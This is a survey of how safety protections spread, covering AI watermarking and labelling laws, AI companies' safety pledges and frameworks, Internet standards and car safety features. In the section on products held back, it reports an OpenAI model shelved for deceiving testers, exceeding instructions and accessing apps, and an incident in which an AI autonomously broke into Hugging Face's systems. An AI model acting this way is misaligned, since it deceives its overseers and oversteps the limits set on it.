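The tests in the table used different models, topics and detectors, so they do not show that textGrain is twice as good. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison. OpenAI's own results also confirm that such watermarks are fragile. Detection fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words, and it was much lower for mathematics than for psychology.

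Programmers complained mainly that Anthropic's watermark would spoil their code. Nemecek and colleagues tested two models on 364 programming problems, with and without a watermark. One model's solve rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with the watermark, and the other showed no measurable loss. The larger problem was that the detector could barely tell watermarked code from ordinary code.

### Who can check the text

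A watermark protects readers only if someone can check for it. Anthropic originally said it would release a detection service to the public. In December 2026 the service was still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to some business customers. OpenAI also limits access, considering applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and cites false alarms and missed watermarks as reasons. These restrictions reduce the risk of false accusations, but ordinary readers get little direct benefit from the watermark.

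Each company also uses its own key, and no shared detection service exists, so a newspaper that wants to check a suspicious letter has to ask every company separately. If ten detectors each had a 1% false alarm rate and made their mistakes independently, almost 10% of letters written by people would trigger at least one false alarm.

Outsiders cannot verify some of the companies' assurances. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, but a company could secretly give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding the key that matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can detect this, so checking would require an independent audit of how the company manages its keys. They also want companies to publish samples with and without the watermark so that others can test its effect on quality.

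### Signed metadata and marks in images

An image file can record the image's origin in its *metadata*, the information stored alongside the picture. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but under the C2PA standard, which an industry coalition developed, the company that makes or edits an image digitally signs the record.

Unlike most text watermarks, the signature can be checked without a secret key, so companies can safely let anyone check it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have public tools for this. But a signature cannot stop someone from deleting the whole record. Taking a screenshot removes it, and saving the file in another format can too. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that social media platforms often remove metadata automatically to save data and protect privacy. An image without a record could therefore be a photograph or an AI image that has lost its label.

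A watermark in the pixels stays with the picture when the metadata disappears, so companies increasingly combine the two. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images from its DALL-E 3 model in 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark. Meta uses visible and invisible watermarks with C2PA-compatible labels, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025).

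Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how many AI image generators marked their output before the EU's rules applied. They chose 50 widely used generators, made at least two images with each, and checked the files and the companies' documentation for marks. Only 19 generators (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images.

| Type of mark | Generators, of 50 |
|---|---|
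| Any machine-readable mark | 19 (38%) |
| Metadata of any kind | 12 (24%) |
| C2PA metadata | 5 (10%) |
| Invisible watermark | 8 (16%) |
| Visible label | 9 (18%) |
| Visible label that users cannot remove | 4 (8%) |

Eight of the ten generators from companies that ran their own models had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Small apps often build on someone else's model, and the developer's watermark does not automatically carry over. Rijsbosch and colleagues failed to find Stability AI's open-source watermark in many of the products that used its models.

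The 38% figure gives a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of images with a mark could be considerably higher. But a mark present when a user downloads an image may be gone by the time other people see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested generators, not platforms, so their results do not show how many marks survive sharing.

### Laws on labelling

Leading AI companies had mentioned watermarking in voluntary pledges in 2023, but governments have since made marking compulsory.

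| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling rules | Yes | Visible labels and hidden marks in metadata |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Since August 2026 | Hidden marks in images, video and audio from large providers, and a free detection tool |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks in all AI-made content, and a visible disclosure for deepfakes |

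California's legislature postponed its law before it took effect. The EU kept the August 2026 start date for its marking rule but gave systems already on the market a transition period. It postponed some other parts of the AI Act for longer. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*, the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

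In the EU, companies that provide AI systems must mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. Those who use a system to make a deepfake, a realistic but false image or recording, must tell viewers that it is artificial. The disclosure rule for text is narrower. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, it generally covers only published text that informs people about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

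Companies that break the EU's rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Enforcement may be difficult, though, because of the 40 image generators for which Rijsbosch and colleagues compared locations, only three came from companies in the EU. The rules also apply to AI products, not the underlying models, so a developer can publish a model without a watermark and leave the duty to whoever builds an app with it.

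There is little evidence yet on compliance. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking by August 2026, but signing only shows that they intend to comply. The survey of image generators came before the law applied, so its 38% figure is a baseline for judging the law's effect. Outsiders cannot easily measure compliance for text while companies restrict their detectors.

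### Case record: Media Manager

- *Capability shipped*: 2022, when ChatGPT opened to the public.
- *Protection specified*: May 2024, with a goal of "by 2025".
- *Protection usable*: not by December 2026, as far as public information shows.
- *Half adopted*: not reached.
- *Latest share*: zero for the tool itself. Website owners can use robots.txt, but this does not cover copies on other sites.
- *What moved it*: nothing so far. OpenAI's support for a shared robots.txt signal came from cooperation at the IETF and is only a partial substitute.

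### Case record: marking of AI-made content

- *Capability shipped*: 2022, as above.
- *Protection specified*: 2024, in the EU AI Act. The pledges of 2023 were less definite.
- *Protection usable*: 2024, when Google watermarked Gemini's text and OpenAI added signed metadata to images.
- *Half adopted*: not reached among image generators in the 2025 survey. No comparable count exists for text.
- *Latest share*: 38% of 50 popular image generators marked at least some of their images in 2025 (switched on).
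- *What moved it*: the EU AI Act for text from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's text watermark and OpenAI's image metadata came before the Act's marking rule applied.

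## AI companies' safety pledges, and releases held back

Media Manager was one company's promise to creators, but AI companies have also made joint safety pledges to governments, some with deadlines. Twenty companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks by February 2025, and 12 had done so by December of that year. Four leading companies have since weakened or dropped pledges to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. But companies sometimes hold back a nearly finished product because it is unsafe.

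### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The commitments had no deadline, and the White House set up no system for checking them.

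Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff access its model weights. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if those documents showed the company had kept that part of its promise.

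The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Part of the commitments | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, with eight companies at zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
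| Share non-public information with the government | Two companies |
| Help citizens understand AI | No company |

The paper also gives 22.9% for weight protection, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business, such as describing a model's abilities, which also helps to sell it. The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret, because weights are among a company's most valuable property and some companies probably protect them but keep the details secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so the study can miss promises they fulfilled privately.

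The scoring can also give too much credit. Wang and colleagues awarded a point for any reasonable step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically passed the questions on watermarking. Because every question counts equally, a company that did nothing to protect its model weights could still score 90%.

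The seven companies that signed the pledge first had an average score of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. Scores from before July 2023 would be needed to test whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The pledge companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Each signatory promised to publish a *safety framework* explaining how it will test for severe risks, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

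The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. It found that only six had publicly met every part of the pledge. Another six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

More companies kept the pledge if any published framework counts. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI. Four more companies had joined the pledge by then, so 12 of 20 had published a framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of their frameworks in 2025. At least seven of the 12 therefore seem to have appeared between January and March, which suggests that the deadline prompted willing companies to publish.

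In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same 12 companies as having published policies. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. These six include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes.

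The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine leading developers but covers only two of these companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, when neither company had published a framework.

Publishing a framework also only brings the protection to the *available* stage. The protection is switched on when the company follows its framework, and enforcing when the company holds back a model that fails. Of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison, nine include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as largely in operation and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, but it relies partly on the companies' own answers.

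*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 documents against a standard for managing risk, and the median score was about 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score 54%, so unsolved technical problems do not fully explain the low scores. Much of the wording was too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

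### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a team for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power the company had already secured. For example, a company that has secured 100 units might promise 20 of them over four years. If it uses 1,000 units in that time, the promised share is 2% of the total.

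Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would settle the question. The promise had no yearly schedule, so it will not be formally overdue until July 2027, more than three years after the team it was meant to benefit ceased to exist.

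### Safety reports after the release

A safety report can help people decide whether and how to use a model, but only if they can read it in time. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. About three weeks later it published a safety report, which outside experts criticized for lacking detail. Google had called the release experimental and said a report would follow once the model was generally available. Calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk if the public can already use the model.

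A three-week delay is short compared with the decades some Internet protections took. But AI companies now replace their models every few months, so a report that arrives a few weeks late is unavailable for a substantial part of the model's life.

Companies can also disagree with their critics about whether a new report is due. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance". After a February 2026 update, Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the newsletter modelrepublic asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The newsletter points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before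 a release.

### Pledges withdrawn

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not add them in time, it would pause development and release.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable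 to provide some safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND calls its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Competition was another reason. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

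Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps all existing safeguards but promises stronger ones only if other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. It also added a public risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls non-binding.

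Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, because they think an honest retreat is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still think it makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely, and worry that competitors will copy the retreat without the extra reporting. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

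In the argument from competition, a pause is a stag hunt, worthwhile for one company only if the others pause too. The argument is strongest against a long pause that would lose a company its position in the market, and weaker against safeguards that a company can sustain alone. Anthropic kept such safeguards in its policy. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it says their cost was reasonable.

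The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026, these three companies and Anthropic reversed bans on military use of their models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. As with the unanimous vote that Avramopoulos proposed, a single holdout could block such a pause. The companies have not defined what would trigger or end the pause, or who would decide.

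### Three products that waited

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of new Windows computers. Recall regularly saves pictures of the screen so that users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to ship it that June, turned on by default. Security researchers then showed that malicious software on the same computer could read the text Recall stored, which might include passwords and private messages.

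Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch and redesigned it. The new version is off until the user turns it on, encrypts what it saves, and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open the saved pictures. Microsoft released it widely in April 2025, about ten months late.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge that February, so a company can hold back a model without a standing promise to do so.

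OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

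### Why these products waited

Each company acted alone, so competition does not prevent every delay. The companies probably acted partly because the problems were concrete. Researchers could demonstrate the attack on Recall, and Mythos produced working exploits. By contrast, Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause based on biological tests that the company considered inconclusive.

The delays were also cheaper than a pause in development. Microsoft could sell its new computers without Recall. OpenAI still had a new model to offer, since it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before it shelved the successor (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company that pauses development has no such substitute and may not know when it can resume.

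Finally, much of the harm would have fallen on the companies' own customers. Recall would have exposed Windows users, and few businesses want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had no comparable group of customers to hold it to its promise of computing power, since customers would hardly have noticed whether the research team got its share.

Public pressure may also have contributed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a surge of concern in September 2026 after several security incidents. OpenAI was facing a class action over one of them, in which its AI autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

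Three cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. Outsiders seldom hear about products that companies cancel quietly, so other releases may have been held back for different reasons. A company might also prefer to call a disappointing product unsafe. That seems unlikely for GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gangwar says promised a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help.

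### Pledges that became law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, made the central promise of the Seoul pledge a legal requirement. The law, as METR quotes it, requires large developers of the most advanced models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

But the company still writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, so it can comply by promising less, just as device makers can comply with British law by promising shorter update periods. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It revised that policy three more times between the February change and the end of May 2026.

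The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The requirement covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators have been able to enforce it for new models since August 2026 and can do so for older ones from August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

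The Act gives few details, so a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. As a speaker explains in *The EU Code of Practice*, companies that follow the code must have a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before or at its release. A report sent three weeks after release, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's came out, would miss that deadline. But the report goes to a regulator, so the public may still have to wait. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

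These laws have not visibly increased the number of companies with a framework. METR counted 12 in March 2025 and 12 again that December, four months after the EU's duties began. Mistral had signed the code but had no public framework in June 2026, although it could have given one to the AI Office privately. Some of the other companies without a framework may be too small for the California law or have models that aren't powerful enough for the EU's rules.

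The laws probably did more to improve existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. The timing is consistent with the laws having an effect, but the companies may also have expanded their frameworks to cover newer and riskier models. The institute's evidence ends two months before the EU could enforce its rules, so it cannot show what the threat of fines achieved.

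The US government still relies on pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House stronger internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several of the same companies agreed in December to ten principles for responsible development drafted by a British foundation.

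### Case record

These entries describe the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.

- *Capability shipped*: 2022, when ChatGPT opened to the public.
- *Protection specified*: 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 added a deadline of February 2025.
- *Protection usable*: 2023.
- *Half adopted*: by March 2025, as the share of the 20 signatories with a published framework (available).
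- *Latest share*: 12 of 20 (60%) in December 2025. Nine of the 20 (45%) had a framework with conditions for halting a release.
- *What moved it*: probably the Seoul deadline for publication, and the approach of legal deadlines in California and the EU for fuller versions. Neither had moved Mistral or Z.ai to publish by June 2026.

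## Deployment rates in larger samples: Internet standards and car safety features

Web encryption, signed domain names and routing security are well known partly because they took so long to spread, so two larger samples give a better idea of what usually happens. Experts judged that about 61% of 251 Internet standards documents had come into wide use. In the United States, common car safety features are expected to take nearly 40 years from their first sale to reach 95% of vehicles.

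### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose engineers design 100 protections, of which 60 arrive within a few years, 15 arrive decades late and 25 never arrive. Historians prefer late victories and visible failures, so they write about two of the quick ones, ten of the late ones and eight of those that never arrived. Someone who read all 20 histories would conclude that 40% of protections never arrive, when the true figure is 25%, and that only 10% arrive quickly, when the true figure is 60%.

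This distortion is called *selection bias*. To estimate a rate, researchers need a sample that they chose without regard to the outcome.

Citation counts are also a poor guide to deployment. In *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2021) counted the academic citations of 20 randomly chosen RFCs from each of the years 1998, 2008 and 2018. The most cited RFC from 1998, with 982 citations, was the first version of BCP 38, the advice on filtering false sender addresses that operators have largely ignored. Firefox and Chrome had both adopted a 2018 standard that had one citation.

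### How many Internet standards came into use

Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues (2017), in *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption*, studied about 250 RFCs to find which features are associated with success. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, used the same expert labels and added data on authors, drafts and email discussions. The set contains 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011. An RFC counts as deployed if people implemented it and it came into widespread, largely commercial use.

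McQuistin and colleagues do not print the deployed share, but it follows from one of their tests. They scored several methods of predicting deployment, including the crude method of always guessing "deployed". Their measure, the F1 score, combines two numbers:

- *Precision* (P) is the share of "deployed" guesses that are right.
- *Recall* (R) is the share of deployed RFCs that the method finds.

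About 61% of the RFCs, or 153 of 251, were deployed. This share follows from the F1 score of 0.757 for the crude method, which always guesses "deployed". F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Always guessing "deployed" finds every deployed RFC, so R is 1. The guess is right as often as RFCs are deployed, so P equals the deployed share, p. That gives F1 = 2p/(1 + p), so p = F1/(2 − F1) = 0.757/1.243, or about 0.61.

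The 61% figure applies to Internet standards in general only if the 251 RFCs are a representative sample. It also depends on what the experts counted as deployment. By their definition, DMARC would probably count as deployed today, although more than half of the popular domains that publish a DMARC record don't enforce it. The figure is therefore closer to the share of standards that were turned on than the share that were enforced.

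Some of the 98 RFCs that the experts marked as undeployed may have spread since, as signed routing records did. The IETF published the standards for those records in 2012, just after the sample ends. An expert who judged them in 2017 would probably have called them a failure, but 70% of routes had a valid record by September 2026.

McQuistin and colleagues had their additional data for only 155 of the RFCs, all from 2001 onwards. In this group the crude method scored 0.724, which gives a deployed share of 57%, or 88 RFCs. Of the other 96, which are presumably older, 65 (68%) were deployed. The older standards had more time to spread and started on a smaller Internet that was easier to change. But with so few RFCs, the gap between 57% and 68% could also be chance.

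### Which standards fared better

For the 155 newer RFCs, McQuistin and colleagues published a coefficient for each feature. Each coefficient is the natural logarithm of the *odds*, the number of deployed RFCs divided by the number of undeployed ones. The coefficient for standards that may require changes across the whole Internet is −1.10, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Five deployed and 15 undeployed are the only whole numbers that fit both these odds and the published significance level. The same method recovers the other counts.

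| Group of RFCs | Coefficient | Deployed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Internet may need to change | −1.10 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Only the two ends of a connection need to change | 0.59 | 36 of 56 | 64% |
| New protocol with an established rival | −0.20 | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| New protocol without a rival | 0.61 | 33 of 51 | 65% |
| Security is one of its features | 0.38 | 22 of 37 | 59% |
| All RFCs in the group of 155 | | 88 of 155 | 57% |

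The clearest result is that only a quarter of the 20 standards that may need the whole Internet to change came into use, compared with 83 of the other 135 (61%). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, even with so few cases. It also fits the threshold models, in which a protection that needs many adopters before it is useful may never get started. Nikkhah and colleagues likewise conclude that such protocols face greater challenges.

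The advantage of changing only the two ends is less certain. McQuistin and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their published coefficients compare each group with even odds (one deployed RFC for each undeployed one). The deployment rate for this group is 12 percentage points higher than for the remaining 99 RFCs, of which 52 (53%) came into use. A difference of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small. The 20-point gap between new protocols with and without a rival could also easily be chance, although its direction is what one would expect if people are slow to leave a system that already works.

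RFCs with a security feature came into use about as often as the others (59% compared with 56%), so there is no clear evidence here that protections spread unusually slowly. With only 37 security RFCs, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 74%, so a moderate disadvantage could have gone unnoticed. Many of them may also be modest additions to protocols that already had security, such as a new cipher for TLS. Software makers can include these in an ordinary update, which is much easier than adding signatures to the domain name system.

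New versions of existing standards did particularly well, partly because the IETF tends to revise protocols that people already use. Still, this suggests that a protection is more likely to be deployed as part of the next version of a popular protocol than as a separate system.

McQuistin and colleagues started with 177 possible features, more than the number of RFCs, and narrowed them down, but their main table still has 48 rows. They highlight any result with a significance level of 0.1 or below, a test that about five of 48 features would pass by chance even if all were unrelated to deployment. One highlighted result, that RFCs with an author in Asia were deployed less often, is based on only 17 documents. McQuistin and colleagues suspect that the labels may favour technology used in North America and Europe.

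### Years spent writing the standard

Internet standards take longer to write than they used to, which delays any protection that depends on a new standard. In Huitema's samples, the median time from first draft to publication rose from 365 days in 1998 to 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 (about three years and four months) in 2018. Each sample has only 20 documents, but the figures that McQuistin and colleagues give for all RFCs show a similar increase, from a median of 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020.

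In the 2018 sample, the early stage took about 80% of the time and was mostly discussion in IETF working groups. Some of this work makes a standard easier to deploy. TLS 1.3 took more than four years and 29 drafts, partly because trial deployments revealed problems when the text was almost finished. Major browsers then adopted it, and it soon protected a large fraction of TLS connections.

Delay may also have reduced support for Token Binding, which ties the token that keeps a user logged in to the user's device so that a thief cannot use a stolen copy elsewhere. The designers presented part of it to two working groups before the IETF decided that the work needed a new group. That part took more than three years to publish, and Huitema reports that some companies lost interest in supporting it, perhaps partly because of the wait.

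The 2018 sample also provides a rough check on the 61%. One of its 20 documents was an opinion piece with nothing to deploy. Huitema rated deployment of the other 19 as high for three, medium for six, limited to a few implementations or partial use for six, and unknown for four. If high and medium count as success, the rate is between 9 of 19 (47%) and 13 of 19 (68%), depending on the four unknowns. Huitema made these judgements within about three years of the documents' publication and warns that the sample is too small for precise ratios.

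Both sets of RFCs leave out ideas that never became standards. Huitema calls this a form of "survivor bias" and suggests studying a random sample of abandoned drafts. If half of all proposals for protections were abandoned as drafts, for instance, a 61% deployment rate among published standards would mean that about 30% of all the proposals came into use.

### How safety features spread through the car fleet

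Car safety features are easier to count than Internet protections because governments register vehicles. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit supported by American insurers, combines registration records with the features of each model. For optional features, it uses data from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose them. It then projects the results into future years. The dates and shares here come from HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024).

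| Feature | First model year | Rule for new cars | Share of vehicles, 2023 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | Required from 2011 | 80% | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | Required from 2018 | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | Industry pledge for 2022 | 28% | 2045 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | None | 30% | 2045 |

Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. HLDI's figures for it include cars on which it was optional, because HLDI had no data on how many buyers chose it. The true share of cars with stability control is therefore probably lower.

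All four features are expected to reach 95% of vehicles 38 or 39 years after their first model year. For the two required features, most of that time comes after the requirement (23 years for stability control and 22 for rear cameras). Most drivers don't replace a working car to get a camera, and the rules, like those for connected devices, cover only new products.

According to Actuarial Review's *The Shifting Vehicle Fleet*, about 15 million new vehicles a year join almost 300 million on American roads, so even a feature on every new car can reach only about another 5% of the fleet each year. Stability control came close to this limit at first. It was available on 25% of vehicles in 2011 and 80% in 2023, a rise of 4.6 percentage points a year. HLDI expects the next 15 points to take another 11 years, because by then many scrapped cars already have the feature, while some owners keep very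 old cars.

Cars also last longer than they used to. The National Safety Council puts the average age of American passenger vehicles at 12.8 years, about 10% more than a decade earlier. This may help explain why HLDI's forecast for when stability control will reach 95% has moved from 2029 to 2034. The earlier date comes from a 34-year estimate that Automotive Fleet reported in 2012.

Some forecasts have also been too low. In 2017 HLDI expected automatic braking to be on about 5% of vehicles in 2021. HLDI estimated the share at 28% for 2023, and the share grows by at most about five points a year, so it must have been at least 17% or so in 2021. Yet the feature is still forecast to reach 95% of vehicles in 2045, the same year Automotive Fleet reported in 2018. Faster adoption by carmakers raised the share early on, but when a feature becomes nearly universal depends on when the last old cars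 leave the road.

HLDI's sample also has a selection problem, since it follows features that were promising enough to track. HLDI expects ten of the 12 features in its 2024 study to reach 95% of vehicles by 2050. One of the other two is headlights that turn with the steering wheel. Carmakers made them standard on fewer models between 2015 and 2020, and HLDI doubts that they will ever reach 95%.

### A pledge that 20 carmakers kept

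Automatic emergency braking became common on new US cars without a law requiring it. Twenty carmakers with 99% of US light vehicle sales promised to put it on at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organisation, arranged the pledge with the federal road safety agency.

Progress was uneven. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that half of the companies had reached 95%, but five were below 50%. Stellantis then went from 43% of its vehicles in 2021 to more than 95% in the next production year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that the last five companies had reached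 the target by August 2023.

Blind spot monitoring, which had no such pledge, is a rough comparison. Carmakers offered it on 61% of model lines in 2016 and automatic braking on 39% in 2015. By 2023, automatic braking was standard on 78% of model lines and blind spot monitoring on 52%. The pledge probably contributed to this reversal, but IIHS may have too, by rewarding good automatic braking in its safety ratings over the same period.

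By contrast, only 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge on AI had published a safety framework ten months after the deadline. The carmakers had promised to equip a specific share of the cars they produced, which made failure obvious. They also reported their progress every year, and a company that fell behind could see that its competitors had met the target.

But the systems carmakers had promised were fairly basic. A 2024 federal rule requires more, including automatic braking for pedestrians in the dark. Mueller writes in *Advanced driver assistance* that the rule was due to apply from September 2029, but that the agency now wants to extend the deadline to 2031. The pledge therefore brought weaker protection than the rule requires, but years earlier.

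### Installed but switched off

Drivers can turn off some safety features, so a feature installed in a car may not be in use. In 2023 researchers checked more than 2,000 vehicles brought to dealerships. Mueller reports that automatic braking was on in 93% of them. Among cars that could warn drivers when they drifted out of their lane but could not steer them back, only 57% had the warning on.

Annoyance is a likely reason drivers turn lane systems off. An earlier study found that drivers were more likely to leave the systems on if the warning was a vibration instead of a beep. A warning that often sounds when nothing is wrong resembles a spurious failure in Trammell's sense, and drivers respond to it as network operators do.

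Newer designs seem to have reduced the problem. The average share of lane systems that were on rose from 51% in a 2018 study to 87% in a 2024 study, according to slides by Moore (2025) in *ADAS and Automated Driving*. The two studies did not compare identical equipment, since many newer systems can steer as well as warn.

Systems that act on a danger also work better than those that only warn about it. Mueller cites a study in which collision warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warnings with automatic braking cut them by half. This is similar to the difference between a network that only logs a false route and one that rejects it.

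### What carries over to software

Software makers can often add a protection without waiting for anyone to buy a new product. For example, Hyundai and Kia had sold some models without electronic immobilisers, which stop a thief from starting the engine without the right key. Replacing those cars with newer models would have taken decades, but in February 2023, after a wave of thefts, the companies began to offer owners a software upgrade. CollisionWeek reports the Highway Loss Data Institute's finding that the upgrade cut theft rates by more than half.

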